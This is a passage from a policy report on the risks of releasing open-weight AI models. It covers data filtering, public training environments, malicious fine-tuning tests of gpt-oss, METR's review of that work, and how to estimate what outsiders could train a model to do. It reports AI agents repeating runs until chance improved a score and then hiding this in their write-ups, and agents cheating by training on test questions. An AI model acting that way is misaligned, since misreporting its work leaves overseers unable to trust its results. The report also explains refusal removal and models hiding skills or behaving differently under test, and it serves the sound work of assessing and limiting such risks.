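The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which in earlier research had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

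Training for 10,000 steps is cheap. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run more steps, but they expect good training text to be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Filtered weights are therefore much safer to release openly if the developer doesn't also publish the text it removed. O'Brien's team withheld the documents it filtered out.

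Another weakness of filtering is that the filtered models used a passage containing the answer well when the researchers put one in the prompt. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with such passages. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage could also just read it, so the model may add little in that case.

Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on an alternative to filtering called modular training, which aims to confine a subject to a separate part of the weights during training so that the developer can remove that part before release. One training run could then produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for the public, whereas filtering needs a run for each. As with a filtered model, the test would be how much data and computing outsiders need to teach the reduced model the subject again.

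### Why skills are harder to leave out than facts

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because a model learns them from a small share of its documents. Without those documents, it has little to infer them from. Reinforcement learning doesn't easily teach the missing facts either, since a model is unlikely to produce an obscure fact by chance and be rewarded for it. Somebody has to supply the fact through text, demonstrations or a search tool.

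*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or behavior such as toxicity. General behavior has many sources, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models resistant to producing it. The filtering method also matters, since OpenAI's research on gpt-oss found one form ineffective. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. A model learns to read code, trace errors and run tests from ordinary programming, and the same skills are used to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

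Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that data. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that raised the overall ceiling on cyber capability.

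Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored 33 percent. The score rose by 48 points even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material, and leaving it in would have added only another 9.5 points. Some relevant data may have slipped through the filter, but the main cause is probably that general training in coding and long tasks also made the model better at hacking.

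The removal also came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the model had probably already learned whatever Kimi K3's pretraining data contained about security, and this was much weaker filtering than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two scores come from finished versions of the model, so they don't measure the work needed to recover the missing 9.5 points. An outsider trying to recover them would need to replace the cybersecurity environments Moonshot removed.

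## Do published environments and pipelines matter if similar tools are already public?

If free substitutes for a developer's environments and code are good enough, including the developer's own in a release changes little, and restricting them would burden researchers and stop almost nobody. This objection is strong for mathematics and coding, but weaker in fields where good environments are expensive and private.

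### What anyone can already use

The largest public collection with available counts belongs to Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-3. The company opened it to everyone on 27 August 2025, after a private test with just over 30 contributors, according to its *Environments Hub* (2025). Two months later, the company had gathered more than 400 environments and tests, partly by paying bounties, according to its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) lists more than 1,000 environments from over 250 creators, with more than 100,000 downloads, by February 2026.

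These counts are a poor measure of quality, because one environment may hold thousands of hard problems and another only a toy exercise. For example, Hugging Face's tutorial *Exploring Environments Hub* shows readers how to train an open model to sort things alphabetically.

However, more environments are available than the library contains. Will Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, points out in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that a benchmark has the same parts as an environment: tasks, a scaffold for the model to work in and a way to grade the result. Anyone can therefore train a model on a public benchmark that comes with an automatic scorer, although the benchmark is then no longer a fair test of that model.

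The main public tools in late 2026 include these:

| Tool | Developer | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Environments Hub | Prime Intellect | Library of environments and tests |
| verifiers | Prime Intellect | Code for building environments |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Training loop for reinforcement learning |
| OpenEnv | Meta and Hugging Face | Shared format for environments |
| NeMo Gym and NeMo RL | NVIDIA | Environments and a training loop |
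| SkyRL | Berkeley researchers | Training loop for reinforcement learning |
| Lab | Prime Intellect | Hosted reinforcement learning |
| Tinker | Thinking Machines | Hosted fine-tuning |

The tools increasingly work together. AI Engineer's *Modern Post-Training* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by Brown, explains that verifiers can load tasks from NeMo Gym and OpenEnv, though support for both was still at an early stage.

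Hosted services remove much of the remaining work. A Lab customer writes a short settings file naming a model, an environment and a number of steps, and Prime Intellect supplies the hardware and the training code. Customers completed more than 3,000 runs in a few weeks of private testing. But at launch the service offered a fixed list of models and trained only a small set of added weights, so it might not have supported a newly published checkpoint. Someone with such a checkpoint could still run prime-rl on rented GPUs.

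Demonstrations are also easy to get. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains that developers of closed reasoning models stopped showing users the full reasoning, so people who wanted to copy it turned more often to open models. Anyone who runs an open model can record every step it writes and use those records for supervised fine-tuning.

### Which subjects the public tools cover

Public materials are strongest in mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer or run a test. INTELLECT-3 is good evidence that these materials are enough to finish training a model well, since it beat the original developer's version on most of the tests run on both.

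Fewer public environments cover tasks that need judgment to grade. When Prime Intellect launched its library, it listed environments it especially wanted researchers to build, including long tasks that use files and memory, realistic multi-turn conversations, code quality and creative writing. That list is more than a year old, so contributors have probably filled some of the gaps. Environments for professional work still look expensive, though. Mercor gave away the training script for its office-work agent in September 2026 but kept selling the tasks.

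Biology is harder to cover. A program can grade multiple-choice questions about it but can't easily check whether a proposed experiment would work. The scarce material in biology may be expert text, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested, along with demonstrations.

Cybersecurity falls between coding and biology. Software can check whether a model solved a practice exercise, and training in ordinary coding environments seems to build many of the skills needed for hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score suggests. Publishing a large, well-tested set of cybersecurity environments would still save others the work of building one, but withholding it wouldn't prevent them from training models to hack.

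### What a developer's own materials add

A developer's environments and pipelines are fitted to a particular model, unlike the general-purpose tools that are already public. This matters most when a training run is expensive. Brown estimates that 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on GLM-5, a large open-weight model, would take three days on 28 servers and cost about $50,000. An outsider whose first three runs failed and whose fourth worked would pay about $200,000. With the developer's settings, the first run might succeed.

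Reinforcement learning on large models can fail in ways that are hard to see. In an example from Brown, software converts the model's tokens to text and later converts the text back to tokens. The second set can differ from the first, perhaps because a template removed an extra line break. The training program then adjusts the weights for tokens the model never wrote. Brown says the resulting numerical problems are especially subtle late in large runs. His team wrote a separate library to prevent them and was still refining settings for individual models.

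A developer's environments may also suit the checkpoint better than public ones, because the developer has usually chosen tasks that its own model solves some of the time at that stage of training. An outsider with a thousand public environments has to find out which ones contain such tasks.

Prime Intellect wrote in August 2025 that a wave of start-ups planned to sell their environments exclusively to a few large closed laboratories, and warned that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025), a summary of an interview with Brown that month, adds that frontier laboratories were also the ones with tested settings and very large GPU budgets. Prime Intellect had a commercial interest in both claims, because its business depends on customers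 believing that the laboratories have an advantage and that its platform can supply it. Still, Mercor's decision to keep its tasks private is consistent with its warning about closed environments.

If a frontier developer published environments of that quality, the release would add something the public collections lack.

### Comparisons that isolate part of the effect

A well-controlled experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same checkpoint and budget, and give only one team the developer's environments, settings and code. The comparisons below are less controlled, but each changes some of these materials while holding other things fixed.

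Ivison and colleagues compared their own set of command-line environments with 12 public sets, keeping everything else the same. The results support both sides of the argument, because an outsider who picked the best public set would have scored less than a point below the team's set, while one who picked the worst would have scored below the untrained model. At the $6,000 to $9,000 estimated earlier for one run, trying all 12 would cost $72,000 to $108,000. Much of what the team's release saves an outsider is therefore the cost of finding a good set.

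A pretraining contest gives a rough measure of how much a better method can help. Competitors train a model with 124 million weights and try to reach a fixed prediction loss in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect reports that a carefully tuned baseline needs 3,290 steps and that the latest claimed record is 2,600, about a fifth fewer. Finding the improvements was probably most of the work, and anyone with the published code can now reuse them. But the model is tiny, and post-training may behave differently.

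Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether knowing a method is enough to get its benefits. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch asked AI agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

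On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for the extra time lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The results from agents that knew about SDPO are more relevant to published artifacts. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any agent, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but Fable 5 didn't match the original result either.

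The agents struggled to turn a paper's description of a method into a working system, so a pipeline, which is code that already runs, might have helped them a lot. Owen and Bye don't report giving agents the finished SDPO code, so we can only guess how much it would have helped.

### AI agents as post-training engineers

Most outsiders would apply known methods to a checkpoint and wouldn't need to invent anything. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and 10 hours on one H100, and had to find its own data and write its own training code. The tests covered four base models and seven benchmarks, and each pairing of model and benchmark cost up to about $30 in GPU time.

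The best agent in the March 2026 paper, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The official finished versions of the same models averaged 51.1 percent, so the agent closed 36 percent of the gap. Some of the gain probably came only from better formatting, since the untrained models scored 18.1 percent when the prompt included a few worked examples. No agent consistently beat that score.

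The average also hides large differences between skills:

| Benchmark | Base models | Opus 4.6 agent | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

Agents sometimes beat the original developers when they train a model for a single skill. An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. Google was training a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only one skill, as would someone trying to push a model past a capability threshold.

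A tested pipeline with working settings would have spared one agent a failure that used up more than half of its ten hours. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, was trying to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing short programs. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, only 38 percent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a second run, but then had to find a missing file before the model would load. After a third run, the model solved 37.3 percent of the programming problems.

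In some runs, the agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. In Epoch AI's study, both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. An inexperienced person who relied on such an agent might not know whether the training had worked. Published training logs and expected scores would let that person check the agent's results.

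Newer agents are better, and some have better infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this from a loosely specified prompt. Sol presumably had access to OpenAI's own training systems, and a published pipeline would give outsiders similar help. In the RSI Arena experiment described earlier, however, agents rarely matched NVIDIA's own finished version.

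Agents seem to be better at engineering than at research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) also judges the model far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Finishing someone else's checkpoint is mostly engineering, so these limits may not prevent it for long.

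### How better agents change the value of a pipeline

Agents can already reduce the human work. In a November 2026 pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot measured only the improvement from one model to the other on one task, but that task is a normal part of building a training pipeline.

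AI can also help make environments, as it did for Ivison and colleagues, so an outsider may not need a team of people to write tasks.

In the invented example from earlier, an outsider needed $2 million to reach the threshold without the developer's artifacts and $200,000 with them. Suppose that $1.5 million of the difference pays for people to write tasks, scorers and demonstrations, and the other $300,000 pays for failed runs. If agents cut the first cost by 90 percent and the second by half, the outsider needs

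$200,000 + $150,000 + $150,000 = $500,000

The medium actor in that example had exactly $500,000 and could now reach the threshold without the artifacts, so publishing them would no longer make a difference to that actor. But the risk from the weights alone would have gone up, because more people could afford to finish the training. If artifacts matter less for this reason, that doesn't show that an open-weight release is safe.

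The savings won't reach everyone at the same time. The strongest agents are hosted, and their developers can refuse to help train a model in a dangerous skill. The open-weight agents in *PostTrainBench* did much worse than Opus 4.6. GLM-5 averaged 13.9 percent and Kimi K2.5 averaged 10.3 percent, although open models have improved a lot since then. Agents also don't remove the cost of the final training run or replace data that only specialists can supply.

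### Who gains from the artifacts, and in which fields

Releasing more general-purpose training code probably makes almost no difference, because prime-rl, SkyRL and NeMo RL are already free. Settings and code that fit a particular large model are more useful. They help most when an actor can pay for one or two runs at $50,000 each but can't afford a long search for settings that work. Such an actor might be a start-up, a university group or a well-funded criminal organization.

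Environments for mathematics and ordinary coding add little beyond convenience unless they are much better than the public ones. A frontier developer's environments for professional work and long tasks with tools could save an outsider from buying or commissioning tasks. Cybersecurity environments would probably save a capable group some time, but less if the group already has good coding environments and a strong model.

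In biology, specialist text and expert demonstrations are the artifacts most likely to matter, especially if the developer filtered that material out of the model's pretraining data.

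## How do evaluators estimate what a released model could become?

The most direct way to find out how capable outsiders could make a model is to train it further before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025 and described the work in enough detail for others to criticize.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Other developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little help in estimating what it can do once someone has trained the model to stop refusing.

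The team first described an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget might be large enough to train one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the larger model's training run at 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The assumption that the attacker can't build such a model therefore depends mostly on the attacker lacking the expertise to do so.

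In one part of the training, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests such as GPQA. In the other part, the team trained the model's biology and cybersecurity skills. For biology, the model practiced using a web browser and answered questions from public and internal datasets. For cybersecurity, it practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

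Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from it by evading its safeguards.

| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological risk | About 20% for experts | Above the experts; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
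| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two baselines, about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published protocols) | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the baseline and o3, above the other open models |
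| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None measured | Slight gain, within the margin of error; 3 points below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | None measured | Solved no scenario without help |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions before the extra training and outscored the experts after it. Part of that rise came from better browsing and knowledge, but the initial score was zero mostly because the model refused to answer. A rule that relied on the released version's score would have treated those refusals as a lack of capability.

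OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on the tacit-knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first. The difference matters little because some of the tests have margins of error of several points. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

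The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and the browser rarely helped. Most of the model's failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points.

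The team then estimated how much an attacker could gain just by trying again. The simple formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one challenge often fail for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues therefore used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve implied that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues thought that many attempts might be feasible in a private copy of a system but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live one.

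These small gains are weak evidence of how much partly trained weights could improve. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, and the team expected only targeted improvements from more. A checkpoint without that training would still have to learn general agent skills, so the same budget could change it far more.

### How OpenAI decided to release the weights

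OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High, rather than using a single cutoff score. The fine-tuned model did no better than o3 overall. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

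The comparison with other open models can overstate or understate the risk of a release. The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from them. However, a developer can also justify each release by comparing it with the last one. If each new model scores two points higher than the one before, ten releases add 20 points, even though no single release looks like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

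They also expected the conclusion to become outdated quickly. They wrote that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its own ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated in the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

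### METR's review

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a review of OpenAI's method in October 2025. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, but it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

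METR saw that draft, along with a detailed description of the training data and a set of transcripts. The transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, because OpenAI consulted its reviewers before running the experiments on gpt-oss. METR could therefore criticize the plan, but it did not try to make its own overall assessment of gpt-oss or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

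METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several of the 17 concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which the earlier o3 model had not beaten the expert baseline. A fault in ProtocolQA could therefore affect whether a model counted as High. An early version of the test did have a fault, which made models look better than they were. OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

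OpenAI also added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, stated its assumptions about the attacker, separated refusals from real failures and plotted how scores changed with more attempts. METR writes that OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, although the table in the review adds up to eight. Across all its outside reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It declined one reviewer's proposal to use a stronger scaffold in every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

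METR and OpenAI still disagree about the threshold. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. In the model card, OpenAI gives baselines for individual tests but doesn't explain how it combines them. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Readers can't tell how close gpt-oss or o3 was to the High threshold, only that the two models were close to each other.

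The study also left out the possibility that another organization does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. METR gives the example of a biology start-up. This possibility matters for releases with training materials, but OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker did not cover it, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it.

### Which developers tested their 2026 releases this way

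Thinking Machines' July 2026 study of its Inkling models, described earlier, comes closest to repeating OpenAI's work, though it resembles the refusal training more than the training in dangerous skills.

Meta mentions no such test in its announcement of Muse Spark Open. But according to PyTorch's post on the release, by a team at Meta, the model shares its base with the later Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta has direct evidence of what more post-training can do for that base.

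If Meta ran the threshold tests on a version of Muse Spark 1.3 that did not refuse, the score would be a good first estimate of what a capable team could reach from the open weights. The estimate wouldn't be exact, because outsiders would start from a finished model rather than the base model and would lack Meta's environments.

Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro measured the effect of removing cybersecurity data, not the effect of further training by outsiders.

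Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the weights. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release," but its description of GLM-5.3's evaluation does not mention such a test.

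A norm that only American developers followed would not cover most of the strongest open models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that ranked above the best Western ones until Meta and the American company Reflection announced their models in October.

### When a low score comes from weak elicitation

Researchers have hidden skills in models to study how often testers fail to bring out a skill that a model has. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well only if the prompt contained a secret password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden skill without the password. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid skills more thoroughly. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning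 worked on a coding task.

Both experiments support fine-tuning as a standard part of testing. But the researchers knew that the model had the skill and how well it should perform once they had recovered it, while a tester with a partly trained checkpoint doesn't know either of these things.

Newer tools measure how much safeguards hide. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, multiplies a model's accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests:

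effective capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly but complies with only 5 percent of dangerous requests. Its effective capability is the product of the two, 3.5 percent. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 90 percent, effective capability rises to 63 percent, so the safeguards had been suppressing 59.5 percentage points.

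This measure, which works for finished models, can fail for unfinished ones. A base model that was never trained to refuse has no safeguards to remove, so its measured gap would be close to zero even though later training could double its accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse some methods of making a model forget dangerous material. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough. A tester who only asked the model questions would therefore miss knowledge that a few minutes of training could recover.

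Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly behave differently when they can tell a test from real use, and argue that testers get closer to a model's worst-case behavior by modifying the weights than by prompting alone. A fine-tuning test still gives only a lower bound on the capability a model could reach, because another team might have better data or luck.

It has become hard to rule out that a model is dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had full control over the model and a large evaluation team, so a smaller developer reporting a low score on a similar question would need to explain why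 its testing was strong enough to trust.

### Choosing the attackers before the test

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with internal methods and data that it never published. When a developer publishes environments and training code along with the weights, testers also need to know what those materials add. To test the whole release, they could start from OpenAI's design and use the 2026 work of Zhang and of Tse and colleagues to decide which attackers to simulate.

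Zhang argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes their results hard to compare. He proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A computing budget covers only one of these. Two groups with $500,000 each might get very different results if only one has trained large models before, or if one has a month and the other has two years.

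Evaluators should also settle the attacker's attributes before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a result can decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic. The threshold should be set before testing for the same reason, and outsiders get more assurance from a threshold they have seen in advance than from one registered privately.

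Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups, each of which suggests a different test:

| Group | What it can do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the weights with ready-made tools and published ways around refusals | Prompt the released model, using the best known methods |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune on a single server with public software | Train a small set of added weights for a few days |
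| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build scaffolds | Run the published pipeline in full and adapt its environments |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, private data and computing | Use the developer's best internal methods |

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards or finish its training, then publish the result for ordinary users to download. A tester who considers only ordinary users' own skills would miss this. If a professional team is likely to publish its version, everyone could get a model that scores as high as that team can make it score.

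### Running the published pipeline

The tester's first training run should complete the developer's own recipe, using the published data, environments, code and settings. If the developer has already done this, as Ai2 had with Olmo 3, it can test the finished model and pay only for the evaluation.

The tester then needs to direct the training at the domain of concern, because a general recipe may do little to improve a dangerous skill. The tester keeps the published training loop, scoring method and settings but replaces the tasks. The new tasks can be harmless ones that use the same skills, as in most of OpenAI's biology tests. The tester must also keep some tasks out of training, as Wallace and colleagues did with the professional challenges, or the final score may only reflect memorized solutions.

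The test should use any demonstrations in the release as well as the environments, because reinforcement learning alone may achieve nothing, as happened with some of Qu's small models.

For comparison, the tester then gives a similar team the same weights and budget but only materials that other people have already made public. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of what the developer's artifacts contribute.

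Results can depend heavily on the random seed, as they did for Bansal and colleagues, so the tester should repeat the important runs. The tester should report the best result as well as the average, because an attacker can also run the training several times and keep the best model.

### From a few runs to an estimate

Testers can't afford to simulate every training budget, but a training run produces checkpoints, so they can plot the score on the threshold test against the amount spent. Wallace and colleagues made such a plot for one of the biology tests, with training steps on the horizontal axis. A flattened curve suggests that more of the same training won't help much. If the curve is still rising when the money runs out, more training would probably raise the score further.

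The invented checkpoint from earlier in the report scored 35 as released, and the rule restricted models that scored 60 or more. Suppose a tester runs the published pipeline on budgets of $20,000 and about $63,000 and gets scores of 42 and 51. A straight line through the two points, with spending on a logarithmic scale, is

S(b) = 42 + 18 × log₁₀(b / $20,000)

where b is the budget. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 18 points, so the line reaches 60 at $200,000. The tester can predict that an actor with $200,000 would cross the threshold without spending that much.

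The line becomes less reliable the further it is extended, because two points can't show where a curve will bend. It predicts 67 for the medium actor with $500,000, who reached 70 in the example, and 96 for the large actor with $20 million, who reached only 80. A score of zero is a bigger problem because it gives the tester no slope to measure, although partial credit can help.

The tester also needs a safety margin. Part of it covers errors in measurement and weaknesses in elicitation, and part covers later reductions in the cost of training. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor of f each year, a budget of b after t years buys as much as b × f^t would today:

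S(b, t) = 42 + 18 × log₁₀(b × f^t / $20,000)

The small actor has $20,000 and could reach 42 at the time of release. If costs fall threefold each year, the same money will buy after two years what $180,000 buys now, and the estimate rises to 59. A measurement error of one or two points would put this actor at or over the threshold. The rate of decline is an assumption, but a developer still has to choose a period as well as a budget, because a small group that can't reach the threshold within six months of release may be able to reach it within two years.

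Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since more people can modify an open model and the developer can't monitor them. They leave the size of the difference to judgment. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model belongs in the green zone, where the developer may release it fully, only if the risk remains acceptable after likely modifications. In the yellow zone the developer should restrict access or release in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release.

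### Cost to small developers

A full test could use up a large part of a small developer's budget. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. Ai2 spent about $2.75 million training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, so testing it against such an attacker could add more than a third to that cost, excluding specialist data. The test would not make sense for the much smaller Olmicro models.

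Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This is reasonable if the developer makes the comparison after further training. Otherwise, a checkpoint that scores far below the best closed models because its developer stopped training early would qualify for the simplified evaluation.

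The test requires expertise and data as well as computing power. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have, and some of OpenAI's biology questions are unpublished. Small developers may lack access to both the expertise and the questions. The test also involves deliberately making a model more dangerous. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions, but a university group with weaker security might find such a model harder to protect. A public institute or specialist nonprofit could run the tests for several small developers and spread the cost, which would also matter if governments made such tests compulsory.

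### Materials that arrive after the release

A test can only include materials that exist at the time. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change in training data, post-training methods, tools or the way they release the model. That would cover a developer that publishes its environments months after its weights.

This doesn't help when the new materials come from someone else. The developer may not know about them, and it has little reason to pay for a test that could only embarrass it. An outside evaluator could instead take the most capable open-weight models every few months and train them with the best materials then available. The results would show how much each model's reachable capability had risen since its release and help the next developer better estimate the margin it needs.

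After release, neither the developer nor the evaluator could withdraw the weights in response to a bad result. If a released model moves into the red zone, Tse and colleagues expect the response to shift to hosting platforms, other developers and the people who defend likely targets. Environments and datasets are just as hard to recall once other people have copies.

A staged release gives testers more time while the developer can still change its plans. Outside partners worked with GLM-5.3, for example, before its weights were public. A developer could use the same period to let an independent team fine-tune a secured copy with everything it planned to publish. If the team made the model more capable than expected, the developer could release the weights without some of the training environments, or offer only hosted access.

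## Which laws already reach checkpoints, training code and environments?

Most AI laws regulate finished models and the companies that train them. Export law is broader because it can cover a product and also the knowledge and tools needed to make it. In October 2026, China proposed using it this way for large AI models. American export law has definitions that would fit training materials well, but it exempts nearly everything a developer publishes. Outside AI, laws on gun kits and chemical ingredients have long covered goods that need only a little more work to become dangerous.

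### China's draft export catalogue

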